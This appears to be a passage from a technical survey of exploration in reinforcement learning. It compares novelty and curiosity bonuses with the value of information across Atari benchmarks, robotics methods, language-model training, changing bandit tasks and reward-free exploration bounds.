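An agent rewarded only for novelty opens every door, however large the penalty, and keeps opening them after it finds the prize. The table shows each agent's expected prize minus its penalties for opening doors.

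| Cost per door | One-step agent | Full plan | Novelty seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

In this game, the novelty seeker can do best only when the agent's beliefs are wrong. Suppose the prize is certainly there, but the agent thinks the chance is only 1%. It then values the first door at 0.0001, and planning the whole search barely changes that figure. If each door costs 0.003 to open, the agent opens none and earns nothing, while the novelty seeker opens all 100 and nets 0.7. If none of the agent's hypotheses includes a prize, it places no value even on a free door.

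Novelty seeking thus protects against a prior that leaves out the reward. Neural networks that learn from scratch often need this protection because their first estimates of reward come from random weights, and after many steps without reward they tend to predict zero everywhere.

### Deep Sea and Montezuma's Revenge

*Deep Sea* is a small test of this problem. An agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. The only positive reward, worth 1, is in the bottom right corner, and each move to the right has a tiny penalty. On a 20-by-20 grid, an agent that moves at random takes the one successful path about once in a million episodes, and in the meantime it learns from the penalties to go left.

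The penalties along the whole path add up to only 0.01. A Bayesian agent that knew the layout and gave the treasure more than a 1% chance of existing would look for it in its first episode. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind included Deep Sea in *bsuite*, a collection of small experiments for diagnosing learning agents. Agents that keep many randomly varied value estimates can solve it, so it now serves mainly as a quick check before harder tests.

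The standard hard case was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to cross a room of ladders and ropes, past a moving skull, before scoring any points. In 2018, random network distillation averaged about 8,000 points, compared with 4,753 for the usual human benchmark. Go-Explore soon averaged more than 40,000. It stores the situations it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. The original version returned by resetting the simulator to a saved state, which competing methods did not do, so the two scores do not fairly compare the exploration rules. In 2020, Agent57, which learns how much weight to give novelty, became the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, after billions of frames of play.

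These results show that agents with novelty bonuses can find sparse rewards, but not how much the bonuses help in general. Early comparisons were encouraging. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested agents on 14 Atari games that had been particularly hard for earlier methods. Agents with a prediction-error bonus learned significantly faster than agents with *ε-greedy* exploration, which usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one. In one game, the player has to resurface in time. The agent learned to do so because its model was bad at predicting the effects of resurfacing, which made the bonus high.

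Bellemare and colleagues compared bonuses across 60 games using the same learning algorithm. After 200 million frames, a bonus of 1/√n did better than no bonus. A bonus of 1/n did poorly, perhaps because it shrank too abruptly. This fits Kolter and Ng's result about bonuses that shrink that fast.

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They added several recent exploration bonuses to Rainbow, then a leading Atari algorithm, and changed nothing else. The bonuses gave no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or on a standard set of seven hard games. On easier games, they sometimes did worse than ε-greedy exploration. An expanded version of the study in 2020 found higher scores on Montezuma's Revenge but no meaningful gain on the other hard games.

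This is stronger evidence about the bonuses than a record score, because a record-setting agent usually differs from other agents in several ways. It suggests that some of the earlier progress came from better networks and more training. It doesn't show that bonuses are useless, since a bonus can interact badly with one algorithm.

### Information-directed sampling on Atari

Information-directed sampling explores without a novelty bonus. Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to Atari with a network that makes ten separate estimates of each action's long-run return. Before each move, the agent computes two numbers for every action:

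- The estimated regret is the highest plausible return of any action minus the lowest plausible return of this one.
- The information gain is log(1 + σ²/ρ²), where σ² measures how much the ten estimates disagree and ρ² measures how much the return varies by chance.

The agent then takes the action with the lowest ratio of squared regret to information gain. If σ² is 1, an action with ρ² = 1 yields 1 bit, while a noisier one with ρ² = 4 yields only 0.32 bits. The agent therefore has less reason to try actions whose results are mostly random.

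The agents trained for 200 million frames on each of 55 games. The scores below are percentages, where 0 is random play and 100 is the human benchmark, except in the last column, which gives points.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN (Thompson sampling) | 553% | 139% | 100 |
| Information-directed, constant noise | 757% | 187% | 0 |
| C51 (ε-greedy) | 721% | 178% | 0 |
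| Information-directed, estimated noise | 1,058% | 253% | 0 |

The first two agents have the same network and a similar training procedure, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. However, they used different optimizers, and most of the scores for rival agents came from earlier papers. Nikolov and colleagues had little computing power for tuning and tried only a few settings.

The zero on Montezuma's Revenge is more relevant here. The agent with estimated noise also scored 0 on Pitfall!, another game with sparse rewards, and 150 on Private Eye, where the human benchmark is 69,571. This is probably the problem of the hundred doors. All ten estimates are trained on the same experience, and if it contains no reward, they all converge to zero for every action. The agent then calculates that it has no information to gain. Agent57 later beat these scores, and value-IDS gave information-directed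 agents a better-founded way to plan several steps towards information.

### Learning what is worth finding out

An agent can form hypotheses about where reward lies by training on earlier tasks, as in meta-reinforcement learning. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) points out that this training has its own sparse-reward problem.

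One example is a robot that cooks in unfamiliar kitchens. It can look around before it has to make a meal. Finding the ingredients earns no reward unless the robot already knows how to cook with them, but it can't practice cooking until it finds them. If training rewards only the final meal, a good search followed by bad cooking gets a low score, and the robot learns not to search.

Their method, DREAM, avoids this circular dependence by training the two skills on separate objectives:

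1. During training, every kitchen has an identifying number. A cooking policy sees a coded version of that number, so it can learn where each kitchen's ingredients are without having to search.
2. A penalty on the amount of information in the code removes whatever the cooking policy doesn't need, such as the color of the walls.
3. A separate exploration policy doesn't see the number. It earns a reward at each step for how much its observations help a decoder to reconstruct the code, minus a small penalty for taking time.
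4. In a new kitchen, the robot explores, the decoder produces a code from what it saw, and the cooking policy uses that code.

The exploration reward is an information gain that counts only information that helped with the task during training. Liu and colleagues prove that optimizing these objectives perfectly gives the highest possible return in the cooking phase, if the exploration phase is long enough and the agent can reach everything it needs during that phase.

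They also prove that DREAM can learn much faster. In their simplest example, one action reveals which problem the agent is facing, and the action that then earns the reward differs between problems. An agent trained only on final reward gains nothing from the revealing action until it has learned how to respond, so it rarely takes that action and gets little practice responding. For a family of problems like this, DREAM needs fewer samples than such an agent, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to Aᴴ × M, where A is the number of actions, H the number of steps and M the number of problems. With 4 actions, 5 steps and 10 problems, that product is 10,240.

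One experiment tested DREAM in a grid world with buses. Four colored buses led to places near the possible goals, and their destinations changed between problems. The gray buses' destinations also changed, but none were useful. Each set had 24 possible arrangements, so fully identifying a problem took 9.2 bits, but only 4.6 of those were about the useful buses. DREAM learned to ride every colored bus and ignore the gray ones. Without the penalty in step 2, it wasted its exploration on gray buses and got low returns.

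In another version, a map showed where each colored bus went, and DREAM learned to read it. Two rival methods trained on final reward did no better than an agent that never explored. Even ideal Thompson sampling failed to use the map, because it acts as if it already knew the problem and so has no reason to read a map.

The hardest test was a three-dimensional world in which a sign showed the color of the object to collect but was visible only from the far side of a barrier. The right object was worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Only DREAM learned to read the sign. The agents trained on final reward learned to avoid all the objects and scored about 0.

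The researchers designed these tests to require exploration that differs from ordinary play, and ran only three random seeds, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other problems. The comparison was generous to Thompson sampling, for which they calculated the best possible score. But two of the other methods didn't use the identifying numbers that DREAM used.

DREAM also doesn't calculate the full value of information. Its objective leaves out any reward lost while exploring, and the designer sets the penalty for time. It could therefore spend several steps on a fact that improves task performance only slightly. The cooking policy still has to find the reward during training, because knowing which kitchen it is in doesn't help a robot that has never cooked successfully.

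### Bonuses with a self-adjusting weight

Most recent work on sparse rewards in robotics adds a bonus for information about the whole environment and tries to control the weight of that bonus. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) trains a group of networks to predict the next state and reward. The bonus is larger when their predictions differ more, so it shrinks as the agent gathers data and the predictions converge.

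The weight on the bonus adjusts automatically, so the designer doesn't have to choose one for every task. It rises when the expected information gain is lower under the agent's current policy than under a slowly updated copy of that policy, and falls when the gain is higher. But the weight depends on the agent's recent behavior and not on how much the information would improve its return, so the value of perfect information doesn't limit the weight.

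The most relevant experiments penalized large movements in three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and walking. As with the doors, each movement reduces the reward, and its benefit appears only after a long sequence. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that explores by adding randomness to its actions, performed poorly with the penalties, especially on the cart and walking tasks. In earlier work, such agents had learned not to move at all. Soft actor-critic with the MaxInfoRL bonus performed best in these tests and effectively solved the pendulum task within 10,000 steps.

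Sukhija and colleagues also compared four agents that added curiosity in other ways. Two of them pursued only curiosity for a fixed share of training and then only the task. They did fairly well, partly because the researchers had tuned the length of the curious phase by hand. Another adjusted the weight it gave to curiosity, which quickly fell to zero and left the agent too greedy. All the agents got the same number of steps in the environment, but not the same amount of computation. In one implementation, 100,000 steps took 39 minutes with the MaxInfoRL bonus and 17 without it. A faster implementation cut these times to 7.3 and 5.6 minutes. The comparison is therefore fair for a robot whose practice time is scarce, but less fair for a simulator in which extra steps take little computation.

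According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), theorists had hardly studied how quickly bonuses for information gain converge when an agent plans with a learned model. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) supplies some theory for a closely related bonus. The agent learns a model of how its actions change the world, then picks the policy that maximizes predicted reward plus λ times the model's uncertainty along the predicted path.

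They prove that if λ is large enough, this total is, with high probability, at least as high as the policy's true return. This makes the agent *optimistic*, so it either does well because the chosen policy is as good as it looks, or visits a place where its model was uncertain and learns something. For many smooth systems, regret then grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes that the agent already knows which states are rewarding and only has to learn how to reach them, which is easier than having to search a hundred unmarked doors. In practice, the researchers tune λ or adjust it automatically, as in MaxInfoRL, instead of using the value from the theorem.

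The experiments are among the cleaner tests of an exploration bonus, because most of them compare the same algorithm with and without it. Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment from what it sees, performed about equally well with and without the bonus on most image-based tasks. But in Venture, an Atari game with sparse rewards, it scored nothing without the bonus and learned to score with it.

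The researchers also taught a radio-controlled car to drift into a parking space. In simulation, the bonus made little difference when the reward steadily guided the car, but it helped more as the reward became sparser. With a sparse reward on the real car, the version without the bonus learned to park in one of five attempts and never left its starting position in the other four. The version with the bonus learned within 20 episodes.

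Two methods from 2026 address other weaknesses of bonuses. If two unexplored places would reveal the same fact, an agent that scores them separately counts the fact twice. *CIG* (2026) scores each step of an imagined route by what it would add to the stored data and the earlier steps, so the fact counts only once. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) uses several curiosity rewards at once to guide learning, but optimizes the final policy for the task reward alone. Cho and Tran report better performance than their baselines with less data. In both methods, curiosity about the whole environment still determines where the agent looks.

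### Where to direct curiosity

*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the robot a hint about where the reward is. For the task "open the microwave door", a language model identifies the door handle as the object that matters, and a vision model outlines it in the robot's camera images. The robot learns to reproduce the outline from each image, and its prediction error is the curiosity reward. This error is largest when the robot sees the handle from an unfamiliar position, so the reward directs its exploration toward the handle rather than the rest of the kitchen.

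The method was tested on five simulated tasks with sparse rewards, with seven random seeds and 300,000 steps per run. It had the highest success rate on every task except opening a cabinet. A general novelty bonus, a variant of random network distillation, often made results worse. With artificial errors in the outlines, the method also lost its lead on the microwave task.

It is less clear how much of the benefit came from better exploration. Agents that used only camera images never saw an outline, so they had less information to learn from. Other agents are better comparisons because they got outlines and a reward for keeping the object in view, but they took the outlines as direct input, so mistakes in the outlines affected them more. Each run took about eight hours with outlines from the vision model and four with outlines from the simulator.

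This curiosity is narrower than open-ended novelty seeking, but it still differs from the value of information because it rewards the agent for an unfamiliar view of the handle even if the view wouldn't help it open the door. If the handle's outline flickered at random, the prediction error would never disappear, and the agent could keep watching the handle for the reward, a small-scale case of the noisy-TV problem.

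The best general bonus also depends on the environment. Mantiuk and colleagues also trained Dreamer agents on curiosity rewards alone, then tested them on new layouts with only the task reward. Novelty and information gain worked best in environments without randomness. In environments with randomly placed obstacles, empowerment did better, because the agent seeking information became fixated on walls that moved unpredictably. Combining information gain with empowerment generally matched or beat either one alone. The comparison is useful for choosing among bonuses, but none of the agents estimated what information was worth to the task.

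### Bonuses for language models that reason

Rewards are often sparse when developers train language models to reason, because a checker marks only the final answer as right or wrong. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts per training step, all 16 fail in 98.4% of steps. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from the problem in those steps.

A curiosity bonus gives failed attempts different scores, so the model still gets a training signal. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two such bonuses. One is based on *perplexity*, which measures how improbable the answer was under the model's own probabilities. The other is based on how much several estimates of the answer's value differ.

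The two bonuses differ in much the same way as prediction error and information gain. A string of random words is always improbable, so a perplexity bonus can reward nonsense unless the designers limit it. Disagreement between estimates should shrink as answers of the same kind accumulate. Neither bonus measures whether an unusual answer would help the model solve more problems. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues' planner, which favors questions with mixed results, comes closer. But it would probably give few attempts to a problem with a 1-in-1,000 success rate, so the model might never learn to solve it.

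Li and colleagues use curiosity to decide when a phone-operating agent should look up how an app works. The agent predicts the next screen, compares it with the real one and adds up the differences for each app. When the total passes a threshold, the agent retrieves the app's documentation and stores a summary. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, this raised the success rate by an average of six percentage points across several language models.

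The best result was 88.8% with GPT-5, compared with 78.4% for the same agent without the summaries. The agent without summaries used both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference. Because the threshold measures surprise rather than usefulness, an app with unpredictable advertisements could trigger a search that doesn't help. The agent limits this waste by using summaries only for the apps its task requires.

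## Tasks that change

In the tasks discussed so far, whatever an agent learned stayed true. Many real tasks change as customers' tastes shift, machines wear out or competitors change their prices. Each piece of information is then worth less because it becomes outdated, but the agent also has a reason to keep looking for new information.

### Answers that expire

Suppose that before each new round of the known standard game, there is a probability p that the type of action 2 is redrawn from the agent's original prior, without the agent seeing it happen. An answer about the current type lasts 1/p rounds on average, so if it is worth v per round, it is worth at most v/p in total. Knowing the type is worth 0.05 this round, so with p = 0.01 the limit is 5. This is the same limit as in a fixed game with γ = 0.99, because a constant chance of expiring works much like discounting.

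That limit applies to each answer separately. The agent has reason to ask again after a while, so its total exploration in an endless game has no limit, although its average rate of exploration does. Knowing the type in every round would add only 0.05 per round, so if each report on the current type subtracts 0.1, the agent can't gain by requesting more than one report every two rounds.

Three agents can buy such reports over 10,000 rounds. The first assumes the world is fixed, so it buys one report and believes it forever. The second knows p and buys reports at the best regular interval. The third seeks novelty and buys one every round. The table shows how much reward each loses, including fees, compared with an agent that always knows the type for free.

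| Chance of a new draw, p | Assumes a fixed world | Knows p | Novelty seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 720 | 39 (buys every 51 rounds) | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 792 | 120 (every 17 rounds) | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 799 | 342 (every 6 rounds) | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 500 (never buys) | 1,000 |

The first agent loses more than an agent that never buys a report and always plays action 1, which would lose 500. One time in five, the first agent's report is "good", and it then plays action 2 forever and attributes every loss to bad luck. The second agent buys reports more often as the world changes faster, until they go out of date too quickly to be worth 0.1.

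The amount of information available doesn't follow this pattern. In the fixed game, an agent rewarded for information gain has only 0.72 bits to collect. With p = 0.01, the new draws add about 0.03 bits per round, or about 300 bits over the game. With p = 1, they add 0.72 bits every round, none of which helps in the next round.

### Rare changes and impatient agents

Rustichini and Wolinsky (1992), in *Learning about Variable Demand in the Long Run*, studied a monopolist who discounts future profits and sets prices while demand changes. They found that the monopolist spends a non-negligible share of the time departing from the fully informed policy, even when the rate of change is negligible and there is plenty of time to learn between changes.

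*Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* finds two regimes in a similar problem. In one, the monopolist experiments to an extreme degree and tracks demand well. In the other, it experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly and eventually gets stuck in a limited range of actions. The optimal policy jumps from one regime to the other as the discount rate and the rate at which demand changes vary.

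The known standard game has a similar jump if the agent can learn only by playing. With γ = 0.9 and a fixed world, trying action 2 is barely worthwhile. With a 1% chance of a new draw each round, it is no longer worthwhile, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tries action 2. If p, the chance of a new draw, is low enough to make a first try worthwhile, later tries will be worthwhile too. After the agent gives up on action 2, its probability that the action is good drifts back towards 0.2, because it becomes increasingly likely that a new draw has happened. The agent therefore keeps returning to action 2, whereas in a fixed world it would have stopped exploring permanently.

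### Predictive sampling

Thompson sampling ignores how long what it learns will stay true. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, illustrate the problem with two coins that pay $1 for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and each round there is a 99% chance that another coin from the bag replaces it.

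One toss reveals everything about the second coin, but that coin is almost certainly replaced before the next round. The best policy is therefore to toss the first coin every time, which earns 99 cents per round. Thompson sampling tosses the second coin in about half the rounds, because about half of its random draws from the posterior are a coin that always lands heads. It earns at most 75 cents per round. If there are many replaceable coins and 99% of them always land tails, Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents per round, because at least one of them nearly always counts as an always-heads coin in its random draw, and it tosses that one.

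*Predictive sampling* changes what the agent draws:

1. The agent draws a plausible sequence of all rewards from the next round onwards.
2. It calculates what each action should pay now if that sequence were the true future.
3. It plays the action with the highest result.

If an action's reward changes slowly, its future rewards are good evidence about its current one, so the result in step 2 varies widely between draws and the agent sometimes explores. If the reward changes quickly, the result stays close to the average. For the second coin, the result always lies between 0.49 and 0.51, so the agent never tosses it. If the world doesn't change, the whole future shows exactly how good each action is, and predictive sampling behaves just like Thompson sampling.

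Liu and colleagues run experiments with actions whose average rewards drift. A coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how much of an action's current deviation from its long-run average carries over to the next round. If the noise in each reward is as large as the long-run spread of the averages, and the agent has not tried an action for a long time, their formula puts the variance of predictive sampling's draws at 56% of Thompson sampling's when the coefficient is 0.9, and at 0.5% when it is 0.1.

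Liu and colleagues found that predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling in all the two-action problems they tried, with coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9. They also compared it with a version of Thompson sampling designed for a fixed world and three rules designed for change: two confidence-bound rules that favor recent data and one rule that restarts periodically. In one test, the action with the higher long-run average changed quickly and the other changed slowly. The fixed-world version of Thompson sampling gradually abandoned the slow action. The three rules designed for change played it often, and in the run the researchers examined closely, they played it whether or not it was currently good. Predictive sampling played it less, mostly when it was good, and earned the most.

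The comparison favors predictive sampling because it used an exact model of how the rewards drifted, which a real agent would have to estimate. The other rules also used some advance information, such as the number of changes.

Predictive sampling also doesn't fully calculate the value of information. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which an action's reward has no noise and changes every τ rounds. Predictive sampling then behaves like Thompson sampling in most rounds, whatever τ is, because the next reward reveals the current one exactly and the rule doesn't take into account how many more rounds will benefit from that information.

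### The entropy rate of the best action

In a fixed world, the entropy of the best action limits how much an agent has to learn, and so its total regret. In a changing world, the agent never finishes learning. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, replace the entropy with an *entropy rate*, which is the entropy of the whole sequence of best actions divided by the number of rounds. They prove that

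average regret per round ≤ √(Γ × entropy rate)

where Γ is the highest information ratio that the agent's rule ever reaches. The proof follows the one for a fixed world. The only real change is that the agent's information gains now add up to at most the entropy of the entire sequence, instead of the entropy of one action.

Under information-directed sampling, the ratio in the known standard game is never above 0.32. The bound works out like this:

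| Chance of a new draw, p | Entropy rate (bits per round) | Bound on regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.098 |
| 0.001 | 0.0041 | 0.036 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.013 |

Always playing action 1 loses 0.05 per round, so only the second and third bounds are informative. The bound also falls more slowly than the rate of change. Min and Russo show that this is partly unavoidable by constructing problems in which every algorithm's regret per round is at least a constant times √(number of actions/average rounds between changes of the best action).

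An agent exploring for the sake of a task needs to track only changes in which action is best. In one of Min and Russo's examples, a company compares two versions of a website while visitors' general mood swings quickly. The swings affect both versions equally, so the better version changes only five times in 1,000 rounds. In simulations, the speed of these shared swings made almost no difference to regret, while the speed of changes specific to each version made a large difference. A news site with 25 article slots replaces about 25 articles during the average lifetime of one article, but by Min and Russo's formula the best article changes only about twice. An agent curious about every click rate would have to track far more changes than one that only needed to know the best article.

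*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) draws a related distinction for robots. In *virtual drift*, a robot that earns points for touching one object meets a new object that it shouldn't touch, but what it knew about the first object is still correct. In *real drift*, the robot starts being punished for touching the first object, so what it knew about that object is now wrong.

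If the best action changes too quickly to follow, Min and Russo recommend a simpler target, such as the best sequence of actions with a limited number of switches, or a sequence that switches only when the current action falls more than some amount D below the best. Both options apply satisficing to a changing task. Without such a target, Thompson sampling keeps exploring to learn what is effectively noise.

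### Noticing that the world has changed

These methods assume that the agent knows how its world tends to change. An agent without that knowledge can treat the world as fixed until it finds evidence to the contrary, then start again. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, build such an agent from three parts:

- an ordinary bandit algorithm for a fixed world
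- a detector that looks for a point in the record where average rewards shifted
- a schedule of forced probes, which try selected actions whatever the algorithm recommends.

When the detector raises an alarm, the program erases what the algorithm has learned and restarts it. The probes are there because a good algorithm soon stops trying actions that look poor, and then can't notice if one improves, just as playing action 1 reveals nothing about action 2. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) argues more generally that passive detection in reinforcement learning can fail because the data contain no evidence of the change, and that the agent then has to intervene to get some.

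Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that if regret grows like √T in a fixed world, it grows roughly like √((N + 1)T) in a world that changes N times. 99 changes therefore multiply the bound by ten. The proof requires changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. In simulations of 50,000 rounds, with no minimum spacing between changes, the method had lower regret than the methods it was compared with across nine kinds of bandit. The difference narrowed as the average number of changes rose from about 9 to 660.

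The probes' contribution is less clear. Before the first alarm, the theorem's schedule for ten actions leaves about 165,000 rounds between sets of probes, which is longer than the whole simulation. The version used in most of the experiments also monitored the algorithm's ordinary choices, which probably revealed many of the changes. An earlier study, *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025), concludes that forced probes may be unnecessary in runs of moderate length. In runs of 10 million rounds, forced probes lowered regret, though the version without them detected nearly as many changes.

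Gradual change is harder to notice than sudden change. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) found that gradual changes in demand hurt a seller more, because they can be practically undetectable while the losses accumulate. They had expected the opposite, since a sudden change can make everything the seller knows worthless at once. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested their method on steady random drift, comparing it with a rule that gives old data less weight. The rule was given the true amount of variation. Their method did better when the drift was slow, but in two of the three kinds of bandit, the weighted rule overtook it as the drift became faster.

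Similar designs now exist for problems with many states. *DARLING* (2026) monitors both the rewards and the transitions between states, and resets its learning algorithm when either seems to have changed. But research on agents that keep learning is young. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a single algorithm is unlikely to do well in every environment.

### How often the appetite returns

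An agent that can detect changes in its task can renew its search for information after each one. In *Diminishing Exploration*, Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024) make exploratory probes rarer over time, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance how many changes to expect. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) applies the idea to actions that change even when the agent isn't taking them. The probes become rarer while the world seems stable and more frequent again after each detected change.

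The limit on exploration then applies to each alarm. An agent in the known standard game with γ = 0.999 requests about 11 demonstrations before it settles on an action. If each alarm returns it to its original prior, ten alarms lead to about 110 more. This limit is still useful because an overseer can count the alarms and check what set off each one. But a thousand false alarms lead to about 11,000 more demonstrations, and under constant rapid drift the agent may rarely settle on an action. The limit is therefore most useful when real changes are far apart compared with the time needed to learn, and false alarms are even rarer than real changes.

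Even a few new explorations can include a dangerous one. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested methods for learning safely, methods for learning continually and combinations of the two on three simulated control problems. The methods generally did not both satisfy safety constraints and retain what they had learned.

Whether the agent can cause the changes also matters. Suppose the world changes only when the agent pulls a free lever, which draws a new type for action 2. An agent that wants only task reward pulls the lever if it knows that action 2 is bad and many rounds remain. It buys a report for 0.1 after each pull and stops once a report shows that action 2 is good, which takes five pulls on average. An agent that values each bit of information at 1 gains 0.72 bits from every pull and report, so it never has a reason to stop.

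## Exploring before the task is known

Some agents have to learn about their surroundings before they have a task, like a household robot that arrives before its owner has decided what it should do. Such an agent can still judge information by its effect on task return if it has a prior over the tasks it might get.

### A prior over tasks

Suppose the agent gathers information now, learns its task later, and then acts. The value of an observation is its average value across the possible tasks, weighted by how likely each task is.

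In the known standard game, action 1 gives a reward half the time. Suppose instead that its reward probability is λ, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and that the agent will learn λ just before play. In the original game, one demonstration of action 2 had no value because one win couldn't change the agent's choice. Now a win raises the expected reward of action 2 from 0.35 to 0.464, which changes the choice if λ is between those numbers. A loss lowers it to 0.288, which changes the choice if λ is between 0.288 and 0.35.

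| Demonstrations watched | Value per later round, λ = 1/2 | Value per later round, λ not yet known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0035 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0067 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| Perfect information | 0.050 | 0.020 |

The first demonstration is now the most valuable, so a one-step rule no longer gets stuck. The values in the last column are exactly one-sixteenth of the Brier reward for learning about action 2. The Brier reward is one of the two curiosity rewards that passed Viteri and colleagues' test. With this prior over tasks, an agent that cares only about task return therefore explores in the same way as an agent with a certain weight on open-ended curiosity.

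The same thing happens more generally as the set of possible tasks widens. Blackwell's theorem implies that any observation that can change the agent's beliefs about its environment is useful for some decision. If the prior covers all decision problems, almost all information about the environment has some value. Television static remains an exception because old frames don't help with later tasks, unless one of those tasks depends on what was on the screen.

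Information still can't be worth more than the average value of perfect information across the tasks. In the example, this average is lower than the value in the original game, so with 100 later rounds and a fee of 0.1, the agent expects to buy at most 20 demonstrations instead of 50. A wider set of tasks makes more kinds of facts worth knowing, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent willing to spend more in total. The agent is willing to spend more if it expects to do many of the tasks instead of just one.

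An agent that is good at many tasks must have learned a lot about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can carry out sequences of goals. Their proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. For example, a robot could choose between a task that succeeds if a door opens on at most 60 of 100 tries and one that succeeds if the door opens more often. A competent robot's choice shows roughly whether the door opens more than 60% of the time.

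If the agent can handle sequences of n goals and its chance of success is always within a fraction δ of the best possible, this method recovers a probability P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. An agent can fail to learn rare events, and one that pursues only immediate outcomes may not need such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random. These theorems concern what a capable agent knows, which it could have learned from someone else's data without exploring.

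### Gathering data for any reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much exploration an agent needs to prepare for every possible task. The agent first explores for a fixed number of episodes without seeing rewards. It then receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and has to find a good policy without exploring further.

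Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The goal is a policy whose expected return is within about ε of the best. The method works like this:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. It uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there as often as possible.
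2. It changes those policies so that they act at random once they arrive, which gives every action a chance.
3. It pools all the policies, repeatedly draws one at random, runs it for an episode and records what happens.
4. It counts the recorded transitions to estimate the probability of each next state.
5. When a reward function arrives, it plans in the estimated model.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues show that the agent can ignore any state that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²). With 100 states (S), ten steps (H) and ε = 0.2, this cutoff is 0.00001. There are 1,000 combinations of state and step, and each one below the cutoff can add at most 0.00001 × 10 = 0.0001 to the return, so ignoring them all loses at most 0.1.

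For the remaining states, the data are enough to predict the return of every policy under every reward function to within ε. This takes at most on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Jin and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. With a known reward, the corresponding figure is H²SA/ε², so preparing for any reward multiplies the number of episodes by S.

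This extra factor arises because the agent must learn in much more detail where each action leads. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states, all about equally likely, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If half of the states give a reward of 1 and the agent knows which, it needs to estimate only the chance of landing in a rewarded state, and its typical error is 0.004. But if someone can choose the rewarded states after seeing where the agent's counts are wrong, the typical error is 0.04. Reducing that error to 0.004 takes 100 times as much data, which is a factor of S, the number of states.

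Later work closed the gap between the two bounds. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ménard and colleagues used an exploration bonus of 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. The faster-shrinking bonus did poorly on Atari, but here it helped reduce H⁵ to H³. Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that H³S²A/ε² is the best possible rate when transition probabilities can differ at each step of an episode.

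Whether this thorough exploration is worthwhile depends partly on how many tasks will follow. An agent that explored separately for each known reward would need about H³SA/ε² episodes per task under the same conditions. One reward-free phase takes S times as many, so at these worst-case rates the two approaches use the same number of episodes after about S tasks. If the tasks involve only a small part of the environment, exploring after they are known can save far more episodes.

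### When the list of tasks is finite

Preparing for every reward function is often unnecessary. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, assume the agent will face N tasks. The agent still explores without rewards. Afterwards it sees a sample of each task's reward at every step it recorded and must find a good policy for every task.

The UCBZero algorithm explores as if every reward were zero. It seeks only a bonus for rarely tried actions, and plans ahead to reach states where that bonus is high. The number of episodes it needs for N tasks grows at most like log(N) × H⁵SA/ε², with no extra factor of S. Going from ten tasks to 1,000 triples log N, whereas exploring separately for each task would multiply that number by 100.

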